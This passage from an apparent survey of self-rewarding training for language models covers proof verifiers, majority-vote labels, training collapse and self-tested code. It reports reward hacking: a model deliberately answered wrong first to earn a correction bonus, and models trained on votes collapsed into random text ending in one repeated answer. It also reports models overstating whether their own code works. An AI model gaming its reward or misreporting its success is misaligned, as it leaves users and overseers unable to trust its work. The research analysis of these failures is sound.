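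The missed errors limited how much Llama 3 8B gained from revision. When the trained model used its own verdicts to decide when to revise, its score on MATH rose from 22.6% to 27.9%. With gold labels instead, it rose to 33.9%, so better judging alone would have roughly doubled the gain.

Xiong and colleagues also tried adding a bonus for successful corrections. An answer that was wrong at first and right in the end received a reward of 1.5, compared with 1 for any other correct final answer. After 150 training steps, the model got 18.6% of MATH-500 problems right on its first attempt and 77.6% after revising. It had learned to give wrong answers first so that it could correct them. The gold labels were accurate, so an outside signal doesn't help if the reward based on it encourages the wrong behaviour.

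### DeepSeekMath-V2 and the grading of proofs

The judge matters more for proofs, because there is often no final answer to compare with a known one. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a proof grader for the Chinese company DeepSeek, then used it to train a model that writes proofs. The outside signal came from mathematicians, who scored a sample of model-written proofs, giving 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or gaps, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw.

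The grader, or verifier, learned by reinforcement learning. It wrote an analysis of a proof and then a score s′, and its reward was 1 − |s′ − s|, where s was the mathematicians' score. A verifier could therefore earn full reward by giving a flawed proof the right low score, even if the errors it described didn't exist.

To close the loophole, mathematicians also graded the verifier's analyses, and a second model was trained on those grades to check whether the reported errors were real and justified the score. Multiplying the verifier's reward by the second model's grade raised the average quality of the analyses from 0.85 to 0.96 without making the scores less accurate. However, these quality figures came from the second model, whose grades the verifier had been trained to increase.

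The meta-judge in Meta-Rewarding, which came to prefer whichever judgment gave the higher score, had no such expert grades to learn from.

Before special training, the proof writer was a poor judge of its own work. When Shao and colleagues asked it to write a proof and assess it in one go, it tended to claim that the proof was correct even when the verifier could easily find flaws. They therefore rewarded it for accurate self-assessment as well as for good proofs:

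$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,\big(1-|s'-s|\big)\,m$$

Here s is the verifier's score for the proof, s′ is the writer's own score for it, and m is the grade for the writer's analysis. An output in the wrong format gets no reward. The table gives the reward when the analysis gets full marks (m = 1).

| Verifier's score | Writer's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
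| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

A writer that admits its proof is flawed gets a reward of 0.24, while one that claims the flawed proof is correct gets 0. Finding and fixing the flaw can raise the reward to 1. These rewards depend on the verifier's accuracy, because if the verifier misses a fatal flaw and scores the proof 1, a writer that also misses it gets 1, while a writer that correctly reports it gets at most 0.76.

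As the writer improved, its remaining errors became harder for people to find, so Shao and colleagues automated the labelling. The verifier analysed each new proof many times, and further checks tested whether the errors it reported were real. Each proof received the lowest score backed by enough confirmed analyses. If no analysis found a genuine problem, the proof counted as correct. In the last two rounds of training, these labels entirely replaced human ones. The paper reports that the automated labels agreed well with experts' judgments but gives no figure.

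Repeated readings can find errors that a single reading usually misses. If the verifier has a 30% chance of noticing a flaw on each reading and the readings are independent, eight readings will find it 94% of the time. If the verifier never notices the flaw, the proof is still labelled "correct", however many times it is read. The last two rounds were self-labelled by a judge whose standards came from the earlier expert scores.

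The finished model both wrote and checked the proofs. For the hardest problems, it started with 64 proofs, analysed each one 64 times, and revised the best for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 checks. Human experts graded the final proofs, which solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam, an American undergraduate competition, the model scored 118 out of 120, compared with 90 for the best human entrant.

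These results are better evidence than the paper's tests on easier problems, where DeepSeek's own verifier did the grading. When the model failed to solve a problem, it usually identified the real faults in its proof, so the checking had become much more reliable than the early self-assessments. The results don't separate the effect of the self-assessment reward from that of the large search.

Kong and colleagues also found that a modest number of expert labels can produce a strong judge. They trained Intern-S2-Preview-35B, an open model, on about 2,000 expert annotations of proofs. Most of these proofs were flawed, which would have taught the judge to reject too many proofs, so they added about 1,200 that models had repaired using the experts' corrections. The judge grades each proof eight times and accepts it only if it passes every time.

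Before training, the model accepted 95.2% of valid proofs and 61.3% of invalid ones in a single reading. If repeated verdicts were independent, accepting a proof only when all eight were favourable would cut these rates to about 67% and 2%. Real verdicts are correlated, so both rates would fall less. With training and eight readings per proof, the model scored 82.1 on a combined measure of accepting valid proofs and rejecting invalid ones, well ahead of GPT-5.5 on the same proofs. The trained model may have had an advantage because it was trained on proofs for the benchmark's own problems, and the test proofs may have been for those problems too.

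### Kimi K2 and judges of open-ended answers

Kimi K2, a very large open model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2025, uses its own judgments only where there is no fixed way to check an answer. It trains on mathematics and logic problems with known answers, and on programming problems with tests. For creative writing and other open-ended tasks, the model compares its own responses in pairs, following written criteria, and the results provide the reward.

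This judge gets its outside signal from problems with known answers or tests. As the model trains on them, the results also update the judge, so it keeps learning which responses were right. Moonshot's developers expected this to make the judge more reliable on open-ended work too. The judge had earlier learned from existing preference data, and people wrote some of its criteria.

Kimi K2's training does not use self-judging to decide whether a mathematical answer is right, so the model's strong mathematics scores are not evidence for self-judged preference data. Whether judging skill carries over from mathematics to essays is a separate question. The published benchmark scores can't show how much the updates to the judge helped, because they measure only the finished model.

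The written criteria can also introduce biases. Kimi K2's judge penalises responses that open with praise for the user or explain their own merits, since either could win undeserved credit. It also discourages phrases such as "I might be wrong". Moonshot's developers acknowledged that this may favour confident answers even when the question is uncertain.

DeepSeek divided the grading in a similar way in its next generation of models. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), rules and test cases are usually enough for tasks that are easy to check, while the model itself judges harder tasks against written criteria. Reinforcement learning trains the model to judge as well as answer, with a small, varied set of human annotations to guide the judging. The report describes the resulting scores as highly robust, but doesn't compare them with scores from a judge trained without the annotations.

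A model may be able to improve somewhat as a judge without outside labels. *ConsistRM* (2026) trains a judge by rewarding consistency in its own outputs, and reports that this works without human feedback for models of several sizes and designs. Rewarding the judge's confidence in individual words instead made it overconfident in wrong ones, made its outputs more alike and lowered its performance.

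## Majority votes in place of a judge's score

A model can label its own mathematics answers without judging them. It solves the same problem several times, and a program treats the most common final answer as correct. *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization* (Prasad, Yuan and colleagues, 2025; first posted in November 2024) replaces the judge's score in the self-rewarding loop with this majority vote. After two rounds, the GSM8K accuracy of Llama 3 8B had risen from 41.17% to 63.91%, close to the 64.29% that the same kind of training reached with gold labels. When other researchers trained on votes for much longer with reinforcement learning, accuracy rose at first and then often collapsed.

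### How votes become pairs

Prasad and colleagues started from the base version of Llama 3 8B because Meta may already have trained the chat version on the gold answers to these benchmarks.

1. The model wrote eight solutions to a problem, without access to the known answer.
2. A program extracted the final answer from each solution and counted how many solutions shared it.
3. If the most common answer had enough votes, a random solution that reached it became the chosen one. A solution with the least common answer became the rejected one.
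4. Training on these pairs produced the next model.

In the first round, the winning answer needed at least half of the votes. In the second, it needed 70% on GSM8K and 60% on MATH, because the first round had made the model agree with itself more often. If V is the number of votes for a solution's answer and k is the number of solutions, each pair has a weight w and a loss as follows:

$$w = \frac{V(\text{chosen}) - V(\text{rejected})}{k}, \qquad \mathcal{L} = -w\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h(\text{chosen}) - h(\text{rejected})\,]\big) - \frac{w}{|\text{chosen}|}\log p(\text{chosen})$$

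The first part of the loss is the DPO loss multiplied by the weight. The second part, divided by the length of the chosen solution, trains the model to make that solution more likely. Pang and colleagues had added a similar term after they saw DPO make correct solutions less likely.

Suppose the eight solutions give the answer 18 five times, 20 twice and 9 once. The answer 18 has 62.5% of the votes, so it passes the first-round threshold. One of the five solutions ending in 18 becomes the chosen response, the solution ending in 9 becomes the rejected one, and the pair's weight is (5 − 1)/8 = 0.5. A 7–1 split would give a weight of 0.75. In the second round on GSM8K, the 5–2–1 split would produce no pair, because 62.5% is below that round's 70% threshold.

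If 18 is right, the pair is correctly labelled. If 20 is right, both solutions in the pair are wrong, and training makes one of them more likely. If 9 is right, training makes the only correct solution less likely.

Voting avoids the rubric's bias toward good presentation. In the coach problem, a one-line solution ending in 28 counts as much as a well-organised page ending in 26. The result depends on whether the model's mistakes lead to different answers. If the model reaches the right answer 40% of the time and each of six wrong answers 10% of the time, the right answer will win a large enough vote even though most solutions are wrong. But if half of the solutions misread the question in the same way, the wrong answer wins.

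On GSM8K, the rank correlation between an answer's vote share and its accuracy was 0.80 with eight solutions but only 0.39 with two. On MATH, it was 0.68 with eight solutions. A higher threshold makes the labels more reliable but leaves fewer pairs, as in the first round on MATH.

| Votes required | Pairs | Accuracy of chosen minus rejected solutions | MATH accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
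| 10% | 6,700 | 18 points | 15.44% |
| 30% | 2,400 | 44 points | 16.34% |
| 50% | 1,800 | 57 points | 17.36% |
| 70% | 700 | 68 points | 14.76% |

The weights also seemed to help. Without them, single-answer accuracy was lower in both rounds on both benchmarks, by between 1.0 and 2.5 points.

### Votes against gold labels

The table gives single-answer accuracy after two rounds. The gold-label runs used Pang and colleagues' method, and the outside judge was ArmoRM, a reward model built on Llama 3 8B. The third row shows results for a model trained to imitate the winning solutions, without any rejected ones.

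| | GSM8K, Llama 3 8B | MATH, Llama 3 8B | GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B | MATH, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 41.17% | 14.46% | 43.14% | 15.70% |
| Outside reward model | 50.11% | 18.08% | 60.04% | 20.74% |
| Votes, imitation only | 56.71% | 16.96% | 52.39% | 15.94% |
| Votes, preference pairs | 63.91% | 19.72% | 64.22% | 23.20% |
| Gold labels | 64.29% | 20.32% | 65.50% | 22.86% |

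On GSM8K, the first model trained on majority votes got only five fewer questions right than the one trained on gold labels, after both the first and second rounds of training. The first round is the cleaner comparison because both runs used only the benchmark's own training problems. In the second, the vote run also used about 5,100 new problems written by the chat version of Llama 3 8B.

Gold labels had a clearer advantage on MATH at first. Votes produced pairs from only about 600 of the benchmark's training problems and gold labels from 2,700, because the model's answers to hard problems seldom agreed. Even with 1,200 generated problems added, the vote run was 1.3 points behind after one round, more than two paired standard errors. More generated problems helped cut the difference to 0.6 points in the second round.

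Part of the 22.7-point gain on GSM8K probably came from formatting, since a solution can win a vote only if the program can read its answer. Using gold labels also favours readable answers, so formatting doesn't explain why the two methods had such similar scores.

The vote run also used some gold labels. Prasad and colleagues held back about 800 problems with known answers from each benchmark and used them to set the threshold and choose which version of the model to keep.

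The outside reward model put more pairs in the wrong order than votes did, even though its training data included human labels for solution steps based on MATH. Votes produced more ties, but ties have zero weight and do no harm. On ZebraLogic, a set of 1,000 logic puzzles, two rounds of voting raised the score of the chat version of Llama 3 8B from 11.6% to 18.1%, while one round with the reward model resulted in 11.3%. In this experiment, the model trained on the test puzzles, but without their solutions.

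Prasad and colleagues concluded that self-scoring would be ineffective without testing a self-judge, citing the self-correction experiments of Huang and colleagues as evidence that models struggle to evaluate their own reasoning. That conclusion is too strong, since Song and colleagues later found that Llama 3 8B gained between two and five points on GSM8K by filtering its own answers. Agrawal and colleagues compared voting with self-judging directly and found that small models chose better answers by voting, but their experiment involved no training. It is unknown how much worse a self-judge would have done in Prasad and colleagues' training loop.

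### Answers that a program can compare

Majority voting needs a short final answer that a program can find and compare with others. GSM8K and MATH suit this well, as do logic puzzles with a fixed grid. Two correct proofs or two good summaries may have hardly a sentence in common, so counting identical outputs would give each a single vote. Programs can also differ in every line and still do the same thing, although their behaviour on tests can be compared.

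Majority voting can also fail when a question has very few possible answers. On a true-or-false question, all wrong solutions reach the same answer, so the right answer wins a vote over many samples only if the model reaches it more than half of the time.

*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this two-answer case to separate two sources of error. One is sampling error, which more solutions can correct. The other arises when the model gives the wrong answer more often than the right one, and more solutions make it worse. If the model is right 60% of the time, a vote of nine solutions is right 73% of the time and a vote of 33 about 88%. If it is right 40% of the time, the figures are 27% and 12%.

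Wang and colleagues propose a method that makes training more cautious when the vote is close. It matched or beat the strongest existing method in 24 of 30 comparisons, but it can't identify a wrong answer that wins by a large margin. The weighting in *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization* has the same limitation, because it gives high weight to wrong answers with large majorities.

### Sharpening on two problems

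Training on votes concentrates the model's probability on answers it already favoured, a process called sharpening. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, derived its effect for reinforcement learning, where a solution gets a reward of 1 if it agrees with the majority and 0 otherwise. If p is the majority answer's share of the probability and β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the current model, the best model under that reward has

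$$p_{\text{new}} = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

One full step multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). The probabilities of all the other answers shrink by a common factor, including the correct answer's if it is among them.

Suppose the model gives the right answer to problem A 60% of the time. On problem B, it gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 50% of the time. If each training step doubles the odds of the most common answer, the model becomes more accurate on A and less accurate on B.

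| | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: right answer (leads) | 60% | 75% | 86% | 92% | 100% |
| B: wrong answer that leads | 50% | 67% | 80% | 89% | 100% |
| B: right answer | 30% | 20% | 12% | 7% | 0% |
| Average accuracy of one answer | 45% | 48% | 49% | 50% | 50% |
| Accuracy of a large vote | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Average accuracy rises only because the model has become more likely to give in one attempt the answer it would have reached by voting. It has learned nothing new about either problem. He and colleagues proved that if the leading answer stays the same and every update raises its share, that share approaches 100%. Each real update moves only part of the way towards the best model, so the process is slower than in the table.

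Their experiments on single problems mostly fit this account. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on each of 25 MATH problems, using a reward for confident answers instead of a vote. On 22 of the problems, the model kept its original answer, right or wrong, and became more certain of it. Two answers changed from wrong to right, and one changed from right to wrong.

Prasad and colleagues' results show the same pattern over several rounds. The share of votes for the leading answer grew with each round, but a third round added less than half a point on either benchmark. On GSM8K, the accuracy of an eight-way vote was 71.49% after the first round and 71.11% after the second, while the accuracy of single answers kept improving.

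### A theory in which the most likely answer is the best one

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, offered a mathematical explanation of self-rewarding in January 2026. Their reward is not a judge's verdict. It is the logarithm of the probability that the model in round t already gives to an answer:

$$r_t(y) = \log p_t(y)$$

With this reward, the ideal update raises each answer's probability to a power greater than one, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 100%. With a power of 2, answers with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% move to 78%, 20% and 2%, regardless of which answer is correct.

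A log-probability reward scores the exact text of a solution, whereas a vote counts final answers. Suppose the model can reach the right answer through ten differently worded solutions, each with a probability of 6%, and a wrong answer through one solution with a probability of 20%. The right answer would win a majority vote over many samples, by about 60% to 20%. The log-probability reward would be higher for the wrong solution, because it is the most likely text.

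The theory measures a model's initial uncertainty by κ, the average of 1/p over prompts, where p is the probability the model gives its most likely answer. If p is always 5%, κ is 20. The model counts as uncertain on a prompt if p is 50% or less. In the worst case, after one round of training on n examples, the share of prompts on which the model is still uncertain is at least roughly √(κ/n), times a factor for the range of models that training can choose from.

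Repeating the process reduces the influence of a poor start. After T rounds, the share of prompts on which the favourite answer has a probability of 1 − δ or less is at most about

$$\frac{1}{\gamma\delta}\left[\frac{1}{\sqrt{nc}} + \sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0}{n}}\;\big(1+\sqrt{nc}\big)^{-(T-1)/2}\right]$$

Here κ₀ is the starting model's κ, c is the lowest probability that any model in the sequence assigns to its most likely answer, and γ is the smallest gap between the log-probabilities of the most likely and second most likely answers. With n = 10,000 examples and c = 0.01, each extra round divides the second term in the bracket by about 3.3. The first term doesn't depend on the starting model. The whole bound falls in proportion to 1/√n.

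Long solutions make this guarantee much weaker. If the model gives each token of a 200-token solution a probability of 95%, the whole solution has a probability of about 0.0035%. With c set to that value, n = 10,000 and γδ below 1, the bound exceeds 100%, so it rules nothing out.

Fu and colleagues call the model's most likely answer "optimal", but the theorem doesn't require that answer to be correct. The theorem shows that a model can become confident and stable by training on its own preferences. This guarantee of sharpening would apply equally to the wrong answer in problem B.

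The theory also doesn't describe the original self-rewarding loop, where a judge could give a high score to an unlikely answer. Fu and colleagues cite that experiment as an example of fast early gains that level off, but the model's chat win rate rose almost as much in the second self-judged round as in the first.

### Early gains and collapse in longer runs

Reinforcement learning can update the model after every small batch and take new votes each time, so it can show whether the gains continue. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B this way. Each step used 16 problems with 32 solutions per problem, and every solution that agreed with the majority earned a reward of 1. They trained on three sets of problems and tested the model on recent AIME and AMC competitions.

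With each training set, average test accuracy peaked at about twice the starting model's. Training on MATH or older AIME problems with majority votes essentially matched the best results with gold labels. On DAPO, a harder collection of about 17,400 problems, accuracy first rose as fast as it did with gold labels. It peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps, at about three quarters of the level eventually reached with gold labels, and then fell sharply. Training on MATH for more than two passes through the data also ended in collapse.

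The reward rose suddenly as accuracy fell. Shafayat and colleagues read the outputs and found nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. Repeating one answer earns full reward because 32 identical answers always agree with their majority. Solving the problems also earns a high reward, but on hard problems, repeating one answer may be easier to learn.

He and colleagues examined the collapse more systematically in March 2026. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO and varied the batch size, the number of solutions, the randomness of sampling and the drift penalty. Some settings delayed the collapse considerably, but even the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

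Rewards based on the model's confidence also failed. Rewarding the total probability of a solution led to very short answers, because every extra token lowers that probability. Rewarding low average uncertainty led to repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict. The rewards that deteriorated most slowly were votes and self-certainty, which measures how far next-token predictions are from uniform.

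The starting model also affected when training failed. With votes as the reward, the base models Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-1.5B failed by steps 40 and 200, respectively. Another 1.5B model, which had already been trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, still had a reward accuracy above 80% at the end of the run. Across seven models, those that lasted longer when trained on votes also tended to gain more from training on gold labels.

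The most unexpected effect came from the number of training problems. In one study, He and colleagues trained a model for exactly 600 steps on sets of different sizes. The model remained stable with 32 or 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more. Larger sets usually protect a model from learning bad habits, and the idea that training sharpens the model's answers one problem at a time does not explain why they did the opposite here.

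### Why wrong votes do little harm at first

Sharpening also does not explain some of the early gains. The first model that Prasad and colleagues trained on votes scored 63.91% on GSM8K with one answer, while the untrained model scored at most 58.80% with an eight-way vote. If training only taught the model to reproduce its original votes, its score should have stopped near 58.80%, apart from improvements in formatting.

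Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, explain how training on majority votes can make correct solutions more likely even on problems where the majority is wrong. All problems in a batch share the same model parameters, so the model's answers to each problem change mainly because of what it learns from the others. In batches of 64 to 128 problems, a problem's own label accounted for less than 1% of the change in its output. In the first batch of 256 problems for Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority was wrong on 76, but the combined update still made correct solutions more likely on 82% of those 76.

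The errors largely cancelled out because they pointed in different directions. On five models, the average update from votes had the same direction as the average update from gold labels, within measurement uncertainty. Wilson and colleagues then corrupted gold labels in two ways and measured the cosine between the resulting updates and the correct ones, where 1 means the same direction and a negative value means partly opposite directions.

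| Share of labels changed | At random | By a rule based on solution length |
|---|---|---|
| About 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| About 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| About 31% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

The cosines slightly above 1 are due to sampling error in a corrected estimate. The contrast is strong evidence that systematic errors do far more damage than random ones. This helps explain why votes can work better than a judge that consistently favors some style. But the size of the effect depends on the bias. An actual reward model scored 0.98 in the same test, only slightly worse than votes.

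Training on majority votes also corrected some answers to new problems. The test used 134 of the hardest MATH problems, none of which the experimenters deliberately used for training. The starting model's majority vote was wrong on 66 of them. After 20 training steps, the majority vote was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as resampling alone would change.

Training with gold labels still worked better than training with majority votes. On 500 MATH problems, 20 training steps with votes raised single-answer accuracy by 23.7 points, compared with 26.2 for gold labels. The accuracy of a 64-way vote rose from 74.7% to 77.2% after training with votes and to 84.5% after training with gold labels. Votes therefore achieved about 90% of the gold-label gain in single-answer accuracy but only about a quarter of the gain in 64-way vote accuracy.

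Evidence from Qwen models needs some caution because, as Wilson et al. acknowledge, these models can improve even with rewards unrelated to correctness. He et al. saw a similar effect when they trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 32 problems chosen because the model's majority answer was wrong. The votes were almost never right, but accuracy on AIME and AMC still rose. Training may have taught useful habits, such as finishing a solution properly, without indicating which answers were correct.

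### How many problems collapse together

Shared parameters can spread bad habits across problems as well as useful lessons. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, used this to explain why training collapses on larger problem sets. Some changes affect only one problem, while others, such as a general preference for a particular number, move every answer in the same direction. In a set of N problems, each problem gets only 1/N of the training, but all of them reinforce a shared preference.

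Ding's model gives every problem two possible answers, plus and minus, with half of the problems initially favouring each. If a problem's favourite has probability p and each vote uses three solutions, the average push towards that favourite is

$$F = p(1-p)(2p-1)$$

The push towards a problem's favourite is zero when the favourite is at 50%, greatest at about 79%, and small again near 100%. Suppose every favourite starts at 60%, and chance moves all problems slightly towards plus. Problems that favour plus are now at about 65% and get a push of 0.068. Those that favour minus are at 55% and get a push of only 0.025 the other way, so the shared preference for plus grows.

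At 90%, the same kind of nudge has the opposite effect. The plus problems move to 92% and get a push of 0.062, while the minus problems drop to 88% and get a push of 0.080, which restores the balance. Collapse therefore depends on whether the individual problems become confident before the shared preference takes over. With more problems, each one takes longer to settle, and the shared preference has more time to grow. The critical number of problems is about

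$$N_c \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2 \ln\big(F^{*}/F(a)\big)}$$

where λ is the strength of the shared influence, δ is the size of the initial chance imbalance, F(a) is the push at the starting confidence a, and F* is the greatest possible push, about 0.096. Halving λ roughly quadruples the number of problems that the model can train on safely. In simulations with λ = 0.1, the starting confidence had a very large effect.

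| Starting probability of each favourite answer | Problems at which collapse becomes likely |
|---|---|
| 54% | 189 |
| 62% | 536 |
| 75% | 8,740 |
| Above 79% | none found |

This matches He and colleagues' finding that small sets were stable and larger ones unstable. It also fits Shafayat and colleagues' finding that the harder problems in DAPO led to an earlier collapse, since models are usually less certain about hard problems.

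Ding then tested the idea on a small neural network that compares the sums of two groups of digits. The network never collapsed when its design removed the shared direction, but nearly every run collapsed when Ding added a strong shared direction back. This is good evidence that the mechanism can cause collapse, but Ding did not test a pretrained language model. Predictions made from the small network before training matched the outcome in 71% of cases, no better than always predicting collapse.

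### Stopping the collapse

The simplest remedy is to stop training in time. Shafayat and colleagues found that accuracy peaked at about the same step on all their test sets, so gold labels for 1% of DAPO, about 174 problems, were enough to choose a good stopping point. Training on only the easiest third of the problems also kept the model stable for three passes through the data. The model reached about the same accuracy as with gold-label training on the whole collection, even when the researchers identified easy problems by how strongly the votes agreed instead of using gold labels.

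They also tried taking all the votes from the starting model and keeping the resulting labels fixed. The model can't raise its reward by changing the majority answer, so this removes the incentive to give one answer to everything. Training became much more stable, with accuracy comparable to that from fresh votes. However, Wilson and colleagues found that fixed labels, though nearly as accurate as fresh ones, produced much less of the update that gold labels would have given.

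Other repairs try to improve the vote itself. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, a 2026 survey, describes SCRL, which discards doubtful majority labels, and TTRL-Guard, which tries to intervene before a wrong majority becomes entrenched. The survey notes that both still tie the reward to the model's own answers. In *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026), a teacher copy of the model instead receives the solution that most samples agreed on, and the model learns to match the copy's predictions without access to that solution. This raised single-answer accuracy by up to 12 points on competition mathematics and science questions, and on new problems it matched reinforcement learning with gold labels on the same training prompts.

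He and colleagues argue that lasting improvement needs a check whose accuracy doesn't depend on the model's confidence. They tested a self-judge on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. The right expression is hard to find but can be checked with simple arithmetic. When trained with its own verdicts as the reward, the chat version of Qwen3-1.7B improved from above 60% to above 80%. The base version improved with one wording of the judging prompt but not with another. In the base-model runs, verdict accuracy fell early in training before recovering.

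## Code judged by reading and by running self-written tests

A computer can run a program, so code offers a check that doesn't depend on the model's confidence. In the self-rewarding run that barely moved the HumanEval score, the judge read the programs without running them. In *ZeroCoder*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a model write both programs and tests, ran them against each other and trained the model on the results. The average score of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on code benchmarks rose from 34.7% to as much as 39.8% without gold labels. It reached 42.2% with ten labelled problems and 43.2% with gold labels throughout. But a wrong program can pass the tests and be rewarded if the tests contain the same misunderstanding.

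### Judging programs by reading them

Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, asked two open models whether their own programs were correct and had them answer yes or no without reasoning first. The researchers then ran the programs on tests the models had not seen, from LiveCodeBench (programming-contest problems) and BigCodeBench (practical tasks that use software libraries). The last three columns follow from the rates they published.

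| | Programs that are right | Right programs accepted | Wrong programs accepted | Accepted programs that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, LiveCodeBench | 55% | 80% | 31% | 76% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, BigCodeBench | 40% | 82% | 65% | 46% |
| gpt-oss-20b, LiveCodeBench | 80% | 50% | 24% | 89% |
| gpt-oss-20b, BigCodeBench | 46% | 55% | 32% | 59% |

Qwen3-Coder accepted 65% of the wrong programs on BigCodeBench, so its verdicts were of little use there. gpt-oss-20b accepted fewer wrong programs but rejected about half of the right ones. It normally reasons before it answers, and letting it do so in a smaller test raised its average accuracy on right and wrong programs from 62.4% to 67.8%.

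Even these figures overstate how well the verdicts would work for preference pairs, which compare two programs for the same problem. When one program was right and the other wrong, Qwen3-Coder gave the right one a higher probability of being correct only about 63% of the time, so about 37% of such pairs would be mislabelled. Much of the model's apparent skill came from recognising problems it tended to fail. Campos and colleagues could predict its success about as well from its internal state before it wrote any code as from its state after it read the finished program.

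Stronger models also approve many of their own failures. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, which require changes to several files in real software. Each model then reviewed its own changes without running them and estimated the chance that they worked. The models succeeded on 35%, 22% and 27% of tasks, but their average estimates were 73%, 77% and 61%. When the changes had failed, 72% of the estimates still put the chance of success at 70% or higher.

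Telling the models to look for bugs cut that share to 45%. In one case, the ordinary review gave a one-line change an 85% chance of working. The bug-hunting review found that a later step would still leave out the new information, and lowered the estimate to 25%. But GPT-5.2-Codex became less confident about good and bad changes alike, so it got no better at telling them apart. The other two models did get better, though with only 100 tasks the improvement could be due to chance.

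Models that judge code can be too strict. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) describes a test of twelve current models on correct and faulty modules in Verilog, a language for designing hardware. All but one missed at most 3.5% of the faulty modules, but the models rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct ones. The models were given these modules rather than writing their own, so the result doesn't show how well they would catch their own mistakes. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) also found that models often reject correct code, and that changing the prompt can reduce one kind of error while increasing the other.

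### Predicting what a program will print

A narrower question is what a program will print for a given input. Running the program gives the exact answer, which can be used for training. In *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models*, Maimon, Yoran and colleagues (2026) taught models to predict this output.

1. They ran millions of Python functions and recorded how the variables changed line by line.
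2. Another model rewrote these records as explanations in ordinary language. The researchers discarded any explanation that ended in the wrong output.
3. They fine-tuned the models on the remaining explanations.
4. In reinforcement learning, the models read a program and an input and predicted the output. A match with the true output earned +1 and anything else −1. The models also practised solving contest problems.

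The training signal came from running the code. After training, CWM, an open coding model from Meta, correctly predicted the output of its own solutions 80.2% of the time on one set of contest problems and 86.5% on another. The official version of CWM was correct 57.7% and 68.6% of the time.

The trained models then used this skill to choose among their own solutions. Contest problems usually include a few sample inputs with the expected outputs. The model predicted what each of its solutions would print for these inputs, and submitted the one whose predicted outputs matched the expected outputs most often. Compared with submitting a single solution, this raised the share of problems solved by 2 to 8 points, although the paper's introduction gives the largest gain as 5.5. Running the solutions on the sample inputs worked even better, slightly for CWM and by a larger margin for Qwen2.5-7B.

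The specially trained CWM could also use its predictions to repair solutions. On one set of problems, revision raised the share of correct solutions from 57.8% to 63.2%, fixing 10.4% of all solutions and breaking 5.0%. With real execution instead of predictions, 65.3% were correct after revision. The gain depended on the special training, since the same procedure lowered the official CWM's score by 4.8 points and Qwen3-32B's by 10.6.

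These are real gains from a model checking its own work, but the check relies on expected outputs that the problem writers supplied. Without them, the model could predict that its program prints 180 and still be unable to check whether 180 is correct.

### Scoring programs and tests against each other

In its basic form, ZeroCoder has no gold tests or reference solutions, so the model has to write the expected outputs for its tests as well as the inputs. The same model writes both the code and the tests, with a different prompt for each.

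1. The model writes eight programs for a problem. Separately, it reads the problem again and writes eight tests, which state what a correct program should return for particular inputs.
2. A computer runs every program on every test and records the passes and failures in a table.
3. A fixed rule uses the table to select the programs most likely to be right.
4. Each selected program earns a reward of 1, and the others earn 0.
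5. The tests earn rewards for agreeing with a selected program and for catching altered versions of it.
6. Reinforcement learning updates the model, alternating between writing programs and writing tests.

Fan and colleagues tried three selection rules. MaxPass selects the programs that pass the most tests. CodeT groups programs that pass the same tests, then selects the group with the strongest agreement. B4 uses Bayesian statistics to estimate which programs and tests are correct, starting from fixed assumptions about how often incorrect programs pass incorrect tests.

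The reward for a test is

$$r = r_{\text{agree}} + \lambda\,r_{\text{altered}} + r_{\text{format}}$$

Here r_agree is 1 if a randomly chosen program from the selected set passes the test, and 0 otherwise. r_altered is the share of altered copies of that program that fail the test. A tool creates these copies by making small changes, such as replacing a plus sign with a minus. An unusable test gets −1 for r_format. The weight λ rises from 1 to 1.5 during training, so that the model first learns to write valid tests and then more demanding ones.

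Without the term for altered copies, a test that every program passes would earn full marks. Removing that term from the version with ten labelled problems lowered Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's average score from 42.2% to 35.3%, close to its starting score.

The training problems came from APPS, a collection of programming exercises. The researchers kept only the problems whose initial tables showed enough variety, because a model learns nothing from a problem if all the programs get the same reward. That left between about 1,000 and 1,400 of the 5,000 problems, depending on the model.

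### What ZeroCoder gained

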